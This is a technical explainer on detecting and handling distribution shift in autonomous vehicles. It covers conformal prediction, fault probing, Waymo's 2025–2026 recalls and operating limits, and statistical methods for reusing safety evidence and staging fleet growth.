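Some published improvements in detecting unfamiliar images may be smaller than they look. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) points out that researchers sometimes fit a detector using images from the same unfamiliar collection they later test it on. Testing on held-back images from that collection shows that the detector has not memorised them, but not that it would recognise a different kind of unfamiliar image. The paper found no inflation when researchers tuned a single setting on a separate collection reserved for tuning.

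Even a correct alarm may not show what has changed. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that standard detectors separated familiar from unfamiliar images well but gave overlapping scores to different kinds of unfamiliar images. A detector could therefore give a dirty lens and a flooded street the same score, although only the flood requires a detour.

An unfamiliar image may also be harmless, so some researchers try to estimate how accurate a model will be on new data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared ten ways to do this on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. The methods worked for certain changes, such as artificial image corruption, but not for all complex real-world changes.

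### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* puts a margin of error around each prediction, based on how wrong earlier predictions were. Suppose a car has made 99 stops since its engineers last adjusted the braking model. They sort the 99 prediction errors by size, and the 90th smallest is 3 metres. For the next stop, they give the model's predicted stopping distance plus or minus 3 metres.

If the order of the 100 stops carries no information, an assumption statisticians call *exchangeability*, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and the interval has the same chance of containing the true stopping distance. This holds even if the braking model is poor, although the intervals will then be wide. Exchangeability fails when the weather changes, because the errors on an icy morning will tend to rank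 near the top.

Even without change, the 90% is an average over all conditions. If one stop in ten is on a wet road, the intervals could contain 95% of dry stops but only 45% of wet ones. The number of earlier stops also limits the guarantee the method can give. With 99 stops, no finite margin can guarantee more than 99%, and guaranteeing at most a one-in-a-million chance of a miss takes at least 999,999 stops.

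### Adjusting the intervals as conditions change

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop the assumption about order. Their method widens the interval after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success. For a target of 10% misses, the rule is

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ × (0.1 − missₜ).

Here missₜ is 1 if the true value fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and aₜ is the share of past errors that the interval may leave out. With their step size of γ = 0.005, a miss lowers aₜ by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes therefore cancel one miss, so aₜ stays level when 10% of predictions miss.

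If *a* falls below zero, the interval becomes infinitely wide and cannot miss, so *a* rises again. If *a* exceeds 1, the interval becomes empty and must miss, so *a* falls. Because *a* can't move far outside the range 0 to 1, its increases after successes and decreases after misses must roughly balance over time. Gibbs and Candès prove that after T steps, the share of misses differs from 10% by at most about 181/T, whatever the data. That limit is about 18 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 1.8 points after 10,000.

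They tested the method on daily stock-market volatility. With a fixed target, the share of correct intervals over two-year periods strayed far from 90% for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive version, the share stayed within the range expected from chance alone. They plotted four of the 12 stocks, chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but report that the adaptive method performed well on all 12.

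The adjustment can still be slow after a sudden change. Suppose the road freezes and every error now exceeds all the past errors that the method uses. If a starts at 0.1, it takes 23 consecutive misses to fall below zero, and the interval is too narrow until then. Updating the past errors with new ones would shorten this delay. A step size of 0.05 would cut it to three misses, but the intervals would then fluctuate more on an unchanged road.

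A later paper by Gibbs and Candès, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), presents a method that adapts to the size of the changes and gives bounds for shorter periods. Unlike their earlier short-term results, these bounds do not require the designer to know how large the changes are. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) still describes the basic guarantee for arbitrary change as weaker, because it holds only on average over the whole stream of data.

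### Why one miss can matter more than the average

*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows that controlling the average miss rate too tightly can make individual predictions less reliable. Over 10,000 steps, even an ideal method with exactly a 10% chance of a miss at every step would average 1,000 misses with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 30. A method that must stay within a few misses of 1,000 has to correct for this chance variation, so it narrows its intervals after a series of successes even though the outcomes have become no easier to predict.

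They find that a method can keep the number of misses within a multiple of √T of the target on any data and still perform about as well as standard conformal prediction on unchanging data. This limit grows at the same rate as the natural size of these fluctuations. Any tighter limit necessarily reduces accuracy at individual steps, and the adaptive method with a constant step size imposes a much tighter one.

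For a car, the more serious problem is that the guarantee allows misses at all. With a 10% target, it allows about 1,000 misses in 10,000 stops. If each miss has a 1% chance of causing a crash that destroys the car, the chance of surviving 1,000 misses is about 0.004%. The misses may also cluster, for example in the first icy hour of winter, while the yearly average stays on target. Like the averages in the theory of ergodicity, this average is only meaningful for an agent that continues after each miss.

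Lowering the target doesn't solve the problem. With a target of one miss in a million and the same step size, the proven margin of error is about 201/T, so the margin takes about 200 million steps to shrink to the size of the target. Adaptive intervals are better suited to predictions that can be wrong without serious harm, such as arrival times.

Conformal prediction can also supply data for an alarm. If the intervals are fixed and the miss rate jumps from 10% to 50%, a CUSUM test on the misses would detect the jump after about 18 steps, again with one false alarm in 10,000 steps. This is useful only if the car can tolerate about nine misses before the alarm.

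### Changes that leave the data unaltered

All these monitors can detect a change only if it affects something the agent observes. Matthiesen, Dekorsy and Popovski (2025), in *Resilient Radio Access Networks*, point out that a system's observations contain much less detail than its environment, so normal and disrupted conditions can look alike. A change can also stay hidden until the agent does something new, as in the earlier mirrored-camera example.

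Nguyen and Huynh (2026) study this case in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*. Suppose a fault reduces a car's maximum steering angle, but the car's current route never needs a sharp turn. Every action the car takes has the same result as before, so its observations have the same probabilities with and without the fault. In the CUSUM formula, D is zero and the delay is infinite. No statistic calculated from ordinary driving can reveal the fault, however much data the car collects. The fault matters only when a new route or an emergency requires a sharp turn.

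The agent therefore has to probe by taking an action just to see whether the response is normal. Nguyen and Huynh's method sends a short pulse to one motor at a time and compares the result with predictions for a healthy motor and a weakened one. It updates the probability that each motor is faulty, then chooses the next probe by weighing how much it should reduce the expected loss against the downside of running it. It then estimates how much strength the faulty motor has left. For each possible future task, it either adjusts the policy to compensate or switches to a fallback.

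Tests of the method used six simulated robots, each running one motor while the others were idle. In most trials, one idle motor dropped to 35% of its normal strength. The robot could make one probe every five rounds until it received a new task. The table shows how often each approach detected the fault in time.

| Robot | Idle motors | Random probes | Nguyen and Huynh's method | Best of seven alternatives |
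|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 | 99% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Hopper | 2 | 88% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 8.5% | 75% | 33.5% |
| Walker2d | 5 | 30.5% | 73.5% | 77% |
| Ant | 7 | 8.5% | 55.5% | 32.5% |
| Humanoid | 16 | 3.5% | 16.5% | 24% |

The fault was easy to find with one or two idle motors but was rarely found with sixteen, because the robot had too few chances to test them all. A car has far more than sixteen functions it seldom uses. In a separate test on four of the robots, the new method found 20% of faults with two probes, 48% with four and 69% with six.

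Detection also did not guarantee a safe decision. For each task, the method calculates a minimum that performance should meet at least 90% of the time. In tests on four robots, performance fell below that minimum in 15% of cases. Nguyen and Huynh acknowledge that their certificates are not formal safety guarantees. Their approach also assumes that only one part has changed and that engineers have calibrated the method for that type of fault.

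### The risk of a probe

A probe can cause the accident it is meant to prevent. A car that tests full braking in traffic may be hit from behind, and it cannot undo the collision. In Nguyen and Huynh's main experiments, each probe started from a saved state that the robot could return to whatever happened. Stronger pulses gave better estimates of the fault, so the most informative probes may be the most dangerous. Nguyen and Huynh leave designing probes under explicit safety constraints to future work.

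Whether probing is worthwhile depends on how often the hidden fault would matter. Suppose a car's full braking power fails with probability 1 in 10,000 per day, and the car needs it on one day in 100. Without tests, the fault stays hidden until an emergency and causes a crash, so there is about one such crash per 10,000 days. With a reliable test every ten days, the fault stays hidden for about five days on average, and the chance of an emergency in that time is about 5%, so testing prevents about 95% of these crashes. But if each test has more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a crash, the tests cause more crashes than they prevent.

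The operator can reduce this risk by testing the brakes and steering in an empty depot before the car goes into service each morning. If another car in the fleet brakes hard in a real emergency, its data may also reveal a fault in the software they all share, but not a worn brake pad on a different car. Neither approach would reveal that a seldom-used diversion has flooded since a car last drove along it. Unless someone inspects that road, the operator will find out only when a car next uses it.

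## Operating limits and fallbacks on changing roads

When a monitor raises an alarm, the car needs a safer option than carrying on. Operators state in advance the conditions in which a car may drive, known as its *operational design domain* (ODD). They also give it a *fallback*, such as slowing down, stopping somewhere safe or asking a person, for situations it can't handle. Both were strained between September 2025 and November 2026, when Waymo's driverless taxis encountered stopped school buses, a blackout, a flooded road and freeway construction zones.

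### Setting limits and recognising them

An ODD covers places, road types, speeds and weather. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) sets the outer boundary. Until 21 November 2025, Waymo's permit covered the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and roughly the city of Los Angeles. The DMV then expanded it to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. An operator can set narrower limits than its permit allows and tighten them within hours when it learns of a new danger.

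How a car detects the edge of its domain depends on the kind of limit. District boundaries and freeway bans are on the map, so the car never plans a route that breaks them. The operator can use weather forecasts to close roads to the fleet before a storm arrives. But if a road crew put out cones ten minutes ago, the car may have only its own sensors, and it has to detect the cones early enough to stop.

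Suppose a car on a wet road takes one second to react and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. From 40 mph (about 18 metres per second), it needs 58 metres to stop. If its sensors can judge standing water only from 40 metres away, it must drive at no more than 32 mph wherever there may be water ahead. Such a speed limit has to apply before the car detects a problem.

### Falling back

Waymo classes its system as Level 4 on the scale set by SAE International, an engineering society. A Level 4 car drives without human intervention within a restricted domain and is supposed to manage its own failures and stop safely. SAE's standard calls the resulting state a *minimal risk condition*. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the term needs a minimum standard. He says a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably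 belongs in Level 3, which requires a person ready to take over.

A safe stop for one car can still cause trouble for others. One night in April 2024, a Waymo car returning to its depot in San Francisco pulled over in an area closed off by cones. Other vehicles, including five more Waymos and some with human drivers, followed it in. The first car's only other route led onto the freeway. State regulators had approved freeway trips with passengers the month before, but Waymo still drove on freeways only with a person at the wheel, so the car couldn't take that route. Staff had to come out and clear the cars, as The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) recounts.

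Waymo's cars can also ask for *remote assistance*, in which a person in an office looks at the situation and sends advice but does not steer. The car usually acts on the advice. This person plays the role of the mentor in the earlier mathematical models.

### Why remote help saturates

Take an invented fleet of 1,000 cars, each of which asks for help once in ten hours and occupies an assistant for two minutes. The fleet makes 100 requests an hour, or 200 minutes of work, so about 3 assistants are busy at any time. In general, the number of busy assistants is

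cars × requests per car per hour × hours per request.

If a blackout makes every car ask every ten minutes, the fleet makes 6,000 requests an hour and needs 200 assistants.

An operator with ten assistants on duty would have plenty on an ordinary day. If requests arrive independently, only about 1 in 400 would have to wait, by the standard formula for telephone queues. In the blackout, the same ten people can answer five requests a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets an answer once every 200 minutes. In that time it drives for 8 minutes, gets help for 2 and waits for 190, so about 950 cars are waiting at any moment.

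Doubling the staff to 20 would raise the number of moving cars only from 40 to 80. Since ten assistants can support about 50 cars when the cars ask questions at this rate, the operator would do better to park most of the fleet before the queue builds up. The operator could also reduce the number of questions, for example by giving every car the same answer at once.

Real queues may be worse than in this calculation, because a waiting car can block other cars, which then need help too. Smith has seen robotaxis blocking one another. He suspects that some operators manage their queues badly, which can make delays longer than a staff shortage alone would. Clearing a jam may require someone to free particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats each request separately.

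### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars detected the dark lights and were designed to treat each junction as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But the cars sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm before they crossed. So many requests came at once that a backlog formed, and some cars held up traffic while they waited. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it first deployed its cars, and they had worked in smaller outages.

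Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city. Tow-truck operators spent hours removing some of them, and the mayor, Daniel Lurie, called the company's chief executive after hearing that cars were blocking emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. Outside experts suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile connection between the cars and their assistants. In an account published three days after the outage, Waymo blamed the backlog of requests and did not discuss the mobile network. It did not say how many requests there were or how long the delays lasted, so outsiders can't tell how much of the jam a lost connection might explain.

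The company suspended its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. It then began giving the whole fleet information about regional power cuts, so that a car can cross a junction where the lights are out with less hesitation. Assistants have less work because the operator answers a question once for all the cars. But this also removes some human checks, so a wrong rule for these junctions would affect more crossings before anyone noticed.

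Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the US government, told Axios that a blackout in California "is not an edge case". New state rules for such emergencies require operators to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds and allow officials to order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A car that is boxed in or has lost its connection may be unable to carry out such an order, so the operator must still plan how to retrieve it.

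### Stopped school buses

In the school-bus case, the change came from Waymo's own software. Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. Waymo's cars have features that keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that release, some cars stopped for a bus, calculated that they might be in its way, and drove on while the stop arm was still out.

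Waymo explained this cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle-safety regulator. The release had reached most of the fleet by mid-September, and the first known case occurred on 22 September. In October, engineers traced the fault while investigating a rise in such events. Waymo installed a correction on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, before issuing the formal recall in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

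The school district in Austin, Texas, which has cameras on all its buses, kept recording Waymo cars passing them illegally. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that a district memo sent on 20 November listed five violations since 5 November, when Waymo had reported that its updates were in place. Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update, but that can't explain the violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January listed in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. These later violations came after the district provided seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars in early December.

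Remote assistance was directly involved in the January incident. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The car sent a query to remote assistance about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

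In that incident, the car's first reaction was right, but its fallback led it to make a mistake. A designer could require stronger evidence for moving than for staying stopped, so that one wrong answer could not set the car moving. But a car that requires too much evidence before acting on advice can get stuck, which Smith raises as a possible cause of the jams during the blackout.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo cars to check whether Waymo's software fix was adequate. NHTSA said that most of the school-bus incidents it identified came after Waymo completed the fix on 17 November 2025. The total number of incidents is confidential, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026).

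The update could have greatly reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the update was complete. Suppose there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 25 in the next 35 weeks of school. Most incidents would have come after the update, but the weekly rate would have fallen by about two-thirds. The later incidents do show that the update did not end the problem.

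### The flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, approached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that it classed as potentially impassable. It slowed down but kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters* (Ferrell, 2026) reports that the flood swept the car into a creek. Slowing down helps with a pothole or a shallow puddle, but it doesn't make deep water safe to cross. Better detection alone would not have saved this car, because it had already detected the hazard and responded wrongly.

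Waymo restricted its fleet the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, with software going back to March 2022, so the weakness may have gone unnoticed through years of driving. When Waymo filed the report on 6 May, it was still working on a permanent remedy.

The restrictions were not enough. About two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and problems with cars driving into flooded areas, SFist (2026) reported. The original restrictions had focused on faster roads, but slower roads flood too.

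### Freeway construction zones

The first freeway failures were in Phoenix, where one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the fleet's awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

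Elliot Slade, a passenger on one such ride in May, said that the car sped up as it passed construction signs and lights and that police chased it. He told CBS News (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*) that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and recalled 3,871 vehicles. Its new software was meant to recognise construction zones more reliably, give them higher priority and slow the car whenever it might be in one. The company also made more remote help available to cars that entered a zone. Waymo began restoring freeway service on 25 June.

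The problem recurred between 1 October and 6 November, when eight cars failed to recognise freeway lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or work vehicles. Waymo tightened its limits on 6 November to keep cars away from such closures, but three more cars drove into coned-off areas on 9 November. These figures come from Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese news report on Waymo's recall filing. None of the 11 events caused a collision or an injury.

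On 11 November, the California DMV barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways. The agency called the cars an "imminent hazard" and noted that the latest incidents had occurred despite an earlier restriction and corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too.

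A second recall filed that month involved software that did not reliably keep a police officer's order in memory. A Waymo car stopped correctly when an officer directing traffic told it to. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from view, and once they had cleared, the car drove off without permission and hit another vehicle. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, about six months after the crash, according to Tiền Phong and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

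### How quickly limits and software change

Operating limits took effect sooner than software corrections whenever Waymo used both.

| Problem | Starting event | Operating limit | Correction on every affected car |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | None | After 56 days |
| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | Same day | Still in development after 16 days |
| Bay Area construction zones | 18 May 2026 | Next day | After 42 days |
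| Closed freeway lanes | 1 October 2026 | After 36 days, tightened again by day 41 | Still in development after 50 days |

Engineers can impose a limit quickly because they only need to know where the cars fail, not why. A limit works best if the car can recognise the boundary without using the ability that has failed. "Stay out of closed lanes" is a weak limit for a car that can't recognise closed lanes, because someone has to tell the fleet about each closure, and a crew may put out cones without notice. A car can follow "Stay off freeways" using only a map. This limit is safer but much broader, so it also rules out many trips that would have gone well.

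Waymo turned down such a limit in Austin. The school district wanted the cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, more than eight hours a day, until Waymo could guarantee that they would obey the law. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, Waymo said its update had already made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. If that was true, the limit would have moved some passengers into more dangerous cars. A narrower limit, such as keeping Waymos off bus routes at those times, might have protected the children with less lost service.

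Regulators can also limit the size of a fleet. In 2023, California asked Cruise, another robotaxi operator, to halve its fleet after an incident with a fire engine, and later suspended the company's driverless service, according to InsideEVs. Halving a fleet reduces accidents and the demand for remote help, but each remaining car is just as likely to make the same mistake on the same road.

### The case for correcting a whole fleet at once

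Waymo's defenders can point out that human drivers can't be corrected with a software update. Police in Austin have to fine drivers one at a time, and the school district issued more than 7,000 citations for passing its buses over roughly the period in which it recorded 24 Waymo violations. Waymo installed its correction on more than 3,000 cars in 12 days. In April 2026, one car's accident led to new limits for the whole fleet within a day. Mauricio Peña, the company's chief safety officer, said in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week and continue to improve.

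Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the school district's police, made the opposite comparison, telling FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of the people cited in the first semester did not receive another citation, whereas Waymo's violations continued. This is a fair criticism of the first correction, but it doesn't show that Waymo drives worse than people do. One person may meet only a few stopped buses in a term, so most people have little opportunity to offend again. A fair comparison would require violations per stopped bus for each group.

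Updating every car at once can also spread a new fault, which is how the school-bus problem began. Operators can limit the damage by releasing software to a few cars first, but rare faults are then harder to notice. Suppose a fleet encounters 5,000 stopped buses a week and a faulty release makes its cars drive past 1 in 200. The release would cause about 25 violations in its first week on the whole fleet, but only about one on 5% of the fleet, with a 29% chance of none. A cautious rollout therefore has to last long enough for the cars to encounter the situations that matter, and until it ends, the rest of the fleet keeps any fault the release was meant to correct.

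Fast correction is an advantage when engineers have found the cause. The November update stopped cars from prioritizing getting out of a bus's way, but it couldn't prevent an assistant from giving a wrong answer in January. Every car on the freeways had the June software by the end of June, but cars were still driving into closed lanes in October.

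## Judging what old evidence is worth after a change

Each software correction in those recalls changed the system that had driven the earlier miles, so an assessor had to decide whether to count the old record in full, in part or not at all. A new city or season raises the same question. An assessor who counts the whole record may miss a new danger, but replacing all of it may take the operator years, and by then the car will have changed again.

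IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, accepts past operation as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are unchanged, according to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*. They object that small changes rarely cause a large loss of reliability, so the old record is still relevant, though less so. It is hard to work out how much less relevant it becomes.

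### Conservative Bayesian inference

An ordinary Bayesian calculation starts with a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. An assessor can seldom defend a prior in such detail, and when the record contains few or no failures, the details strongly affect the answer. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, she states only the beliefs she can defend, and the calculation uses whichever prior consistent with them gives the least confidence in the claim. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) sets out an early version.

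Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any road test, that a car's rate of fatal events is at most a hundredth of the human rate. She wants to be 95% confident that it is no worse than the human rate. The worst prior puts the whole 90% exactly at the hundredth, because a lower rate would fit a clean record better and so raise her confidence. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate, where the car fails the claim but still has the best chance of a clean record. After n clean miles, her confidence is

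0.9 × e^(−εn) / (0.9 × e^(−εn) + 0.1 × e^(−pn)),

where p is the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and ε is a hundredth of that.

Zhao and colleagues calculate that this confidence reaches 95% after 69 million miles, compared with 275 million by the rule of three. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, she needs 476 million. The reduction in miles comes from what she knew before the test, for instance from verifying a simple emergency-stop system. She also cannot use these beliefs to claim a rate below ε, however far the car drives.

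### From winter to summer

An assessor reusing an old record adds a belief about how the old and new conditions compare. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of one car that drives in the same city in winter and then in summer, with unchanged software. Adverse scenarios, such as rain or poor visibility, make up 14% of its winter driving and 9% of its summer driving.

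The assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 winter scenarios, and equally confident about summer. She is also 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. She wants to claim that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate a confidence of 0.844 from 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter record. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the earlier winter raises it to about 0.899. They estimate that these 1,000 old scenarios can replace about 120 new ones.

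Their confidence figures look too high for a method that promises the worst case. The prior below satisfies all three of the assessor's beliefs.

| Prior weight | Failures in winter | Failures in summer | Chance of the clean record | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 89% | 0.621 |
| 10% | None | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 82% | 0.082 |
| 10% | Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 0.030 |
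| 10% | Every scenario | 1 in 10,000 | 0% | 0 |

The claim about summer is true in the top and bottom rows, so confidence in it is 0.621 divided by the column's total of 0.733, or 0.85. A worst-case figure cannot be higher than the result from any permitted prior, so 0.899 cannot be the worst case for these beliefs. Salako and colleagues' 2021 formula also gives 0.85. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues omit their proof for brevity, so the source of the difference is unclear.

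Without the 1,000 old winter scenarios, the same prior gives 0.83, so they add only two percentage points, as much as about 160 extra summer scenarios would. In both calculations, an old scenario is worth much less than a new one, somewhere between an eighth and a sixth as much.

### Why a longer old record can lower confidence

The second row of the table describes a car that is perfect in winter and unacceptable in summer. Winter driving can't rule this car out, because it would always produce a clean winter record. With 10,000 clean winter scenarios instead of 1,000, confidence falls to about 0.76, which is lower than with no winter record at all. A car that fails once in 10,000 scenarios would probably have failed by then, so the long clean record favors the second row over the first. Zhao and colleagues call this the "too good to be true" case.

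Hardly anyone would believe that a car could never fail in the dark and rain but become dangerous in sunshine. The assessor allowed for such a car only because she never stated a belief that ruled it out. Salako and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method exposes gaps in her stated beliefs, since she can then look for evidence to close them. They add that choosing whichever belief gives the most favourable answer would be unethical and dangerous.

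### What a small doubt costs

Zhao and colleagues also consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a fatal event in one city and then moves to another. The table shows how many more miles it must drive without a fatal event before the assessor can again be 95% confident that it matches human drivers. The same calculation applies if the car stays in the same city but its software changes.

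| Confidence that the new city or software is no worse | New clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The old miles count in full only if the assessor is completely certain of the comparison between the two cities. If she is 80% confident in it, the car needs more miles in the second city than it needed in the first. This is because she started the first assessment with 90% confidence that the car had met a very demanding target, while for the second city she has only the comparison. If the reasons for her original confidence also apply there, she should say so and include that confidence as a separate belief.

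The seasonal example likewise depends on her 90% confidence that summer is no worse. The same statistics would not support a move from summer to winter, because adverse scenarios would then rise from 9% to 14%. The summer record might still be useful, because if the car is as reliable as before within each kind of scenario, its overall failure rate can rise by at most a factor of 14/9, or about 1.6. But "adverse" covers both rain, which the car drove in during summer, and ice, which it did not, so the summer record puts no bound on its failure rate on ice.

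Even the move to summer needs more support than a smaller share of bad weather, because summer may also bring more cyclists and more children playing in the street. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave it to future work to derive the 90% from measured differences between the two seasons.

### Evidence that a change is no worse

Salako and colleagues discuss several kinds of change that can justify a claim of "no worse". Applied to a car, they look like this:

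| Change | Reason to expect no loss of safety | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers fix a known fault | Some of the old failures can no longer happen | The fix introduces a new fault |
| Engineers add an independent monitor that can stop the car | The car should fail only where it would have failed before | Needless stops cause new crashes |
| The car moves from a harsh test track to ordinary roads | Dangerous situations are rarer | The roads contain a danger that the track lacked |
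| A team rebuilds the software with better methods | Software built that way is usually more reliable | This version is an unusually poor one |

To put the test-track argument in numbers, suppose a car fails in 1 in 1,000 icy scenarios and 1 in 10,000 clear ones. On a track where 30% of scenarios are icy, it fails in 0.037% of all scenarios. On roads where 5% are icy, it fails in about 0.015%. The car fails less often on the roads whatever the two failure rates are, as long as ice is the more dangerous condition and the car handles ice on the road as well as it did on the track.

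Salako and colleagues suggest deciding how much doubt to allow by looking at how often similar changes have reduced reliability. If 4 of a developer's last 200 comparable fixes made things worse, the assessor has grounds for 98% confidence that the next one won't. The assessor must count failures such as the Waymo release that led cars to pass stopped school buses. A developer that records only whether each fix solved its intended problem cannot supply this count.

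### Releasing a fleet in stages

An assessor may have enough evidence to approve ten cars but not a thousand. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), by Koopman and Wagner, describes this problem as circular, because only large-scale operation can show how safe a car is, so the operator cannot be highly confident in its safety before operating at that scale. They propose combining validation and sound engineering with feedback after release and a good safety culture.

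Operators usually deal with this problem by releasing cars in stages, adding more as the accident-free record grows. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate how large each stage can be. Their simplest model starts from the probability that the system has no dangerous design fault.

Suppose that probability is 92%, leaving an 8% chance of a fault, and a fleet has completed 1,000 car-days without a mishap. The fault that poses the greatest risk over the next 5,000 car-days is rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to appear soon. It would cause a mishap about once in 2,700 car-days. Such a fault had a 69% chance of staying hidden for the first 1,000, so the clean record lowers its probability only from 8% to 5.7%. If it exists, it has an 84% chance of causing a mishap in the next 5,000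 car-days. The overall risk for that period is therefore about 4.8%.

The operator can be 95% confident about five times as much driving as the fleet has already done. Bishop and colleagues call this the *confidence horizon*. For a fleet of fixed size, one clean year gives that confidence about the next five years. If the operator keeps adding cars at a steady rate, total driving grows with the square of time. It then reaches six times its current amount in √6, or 2.45, times as long, so one clean year gives the same confidence about roughly the next year and a half.

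Suddenly expanding a fleet sharply shortens the horizon, the period of future operation that past evidence supports. In one example, running five vehicles for two years supports ten more years at that fleet size. If the factory then starts adding ten vehicles a month, the horizon drops to ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps it above 15 months.

### What staging cannot show

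Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that the model suits a driverless truck in a mine better than a city taxi. Few people would assign a substantial probability to a taxi's software being free of dangerous faults. A single accident caused by the software also proves that it had such a fault, and the operator's confidence then collapses. But a car that meets a target of one serious accident per 100 million kilometres still has about a 10% chance of having one in its first 10 million, and the model cannot distinguish a car that was unlucky in this way from a dangerous one.

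Staging also does not make the first crash less likely for a given amount of driving. If a fault causes one death per million trips, the chance of a death in the first 100,000 trips is about 10%, whether ten cars make those trips or a thousand.

Staging can limit the harm that follows a first death. Suppose each car makes 20 trips a day, and the operator takes ten days to establish that the software was to blame. In that time, a fleet of ten makes 2,000 trips, with a 0.2% chance of another death, while a fleet of 3,000 makes 600,000 trips, with a 45% chance. This is a strong reason to start with a small fleet, but it doesn't protect the first victim, so the operator needs good evidence from verification, simulation and closed tracks before the first trip.

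A growing fleet can also leave some conditions entirely untested. Bishop and colleagues note that a single test vehicle cannot cover every region where the fleet will operate. Similarly, an operator whose fleet reaches full size in September has no evidence of how that release handles ice. If the software is updated while the fleet is growing, miles from the earlier version extend the horizon only if the new version is no worse.

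### Keeping the safety case up to date

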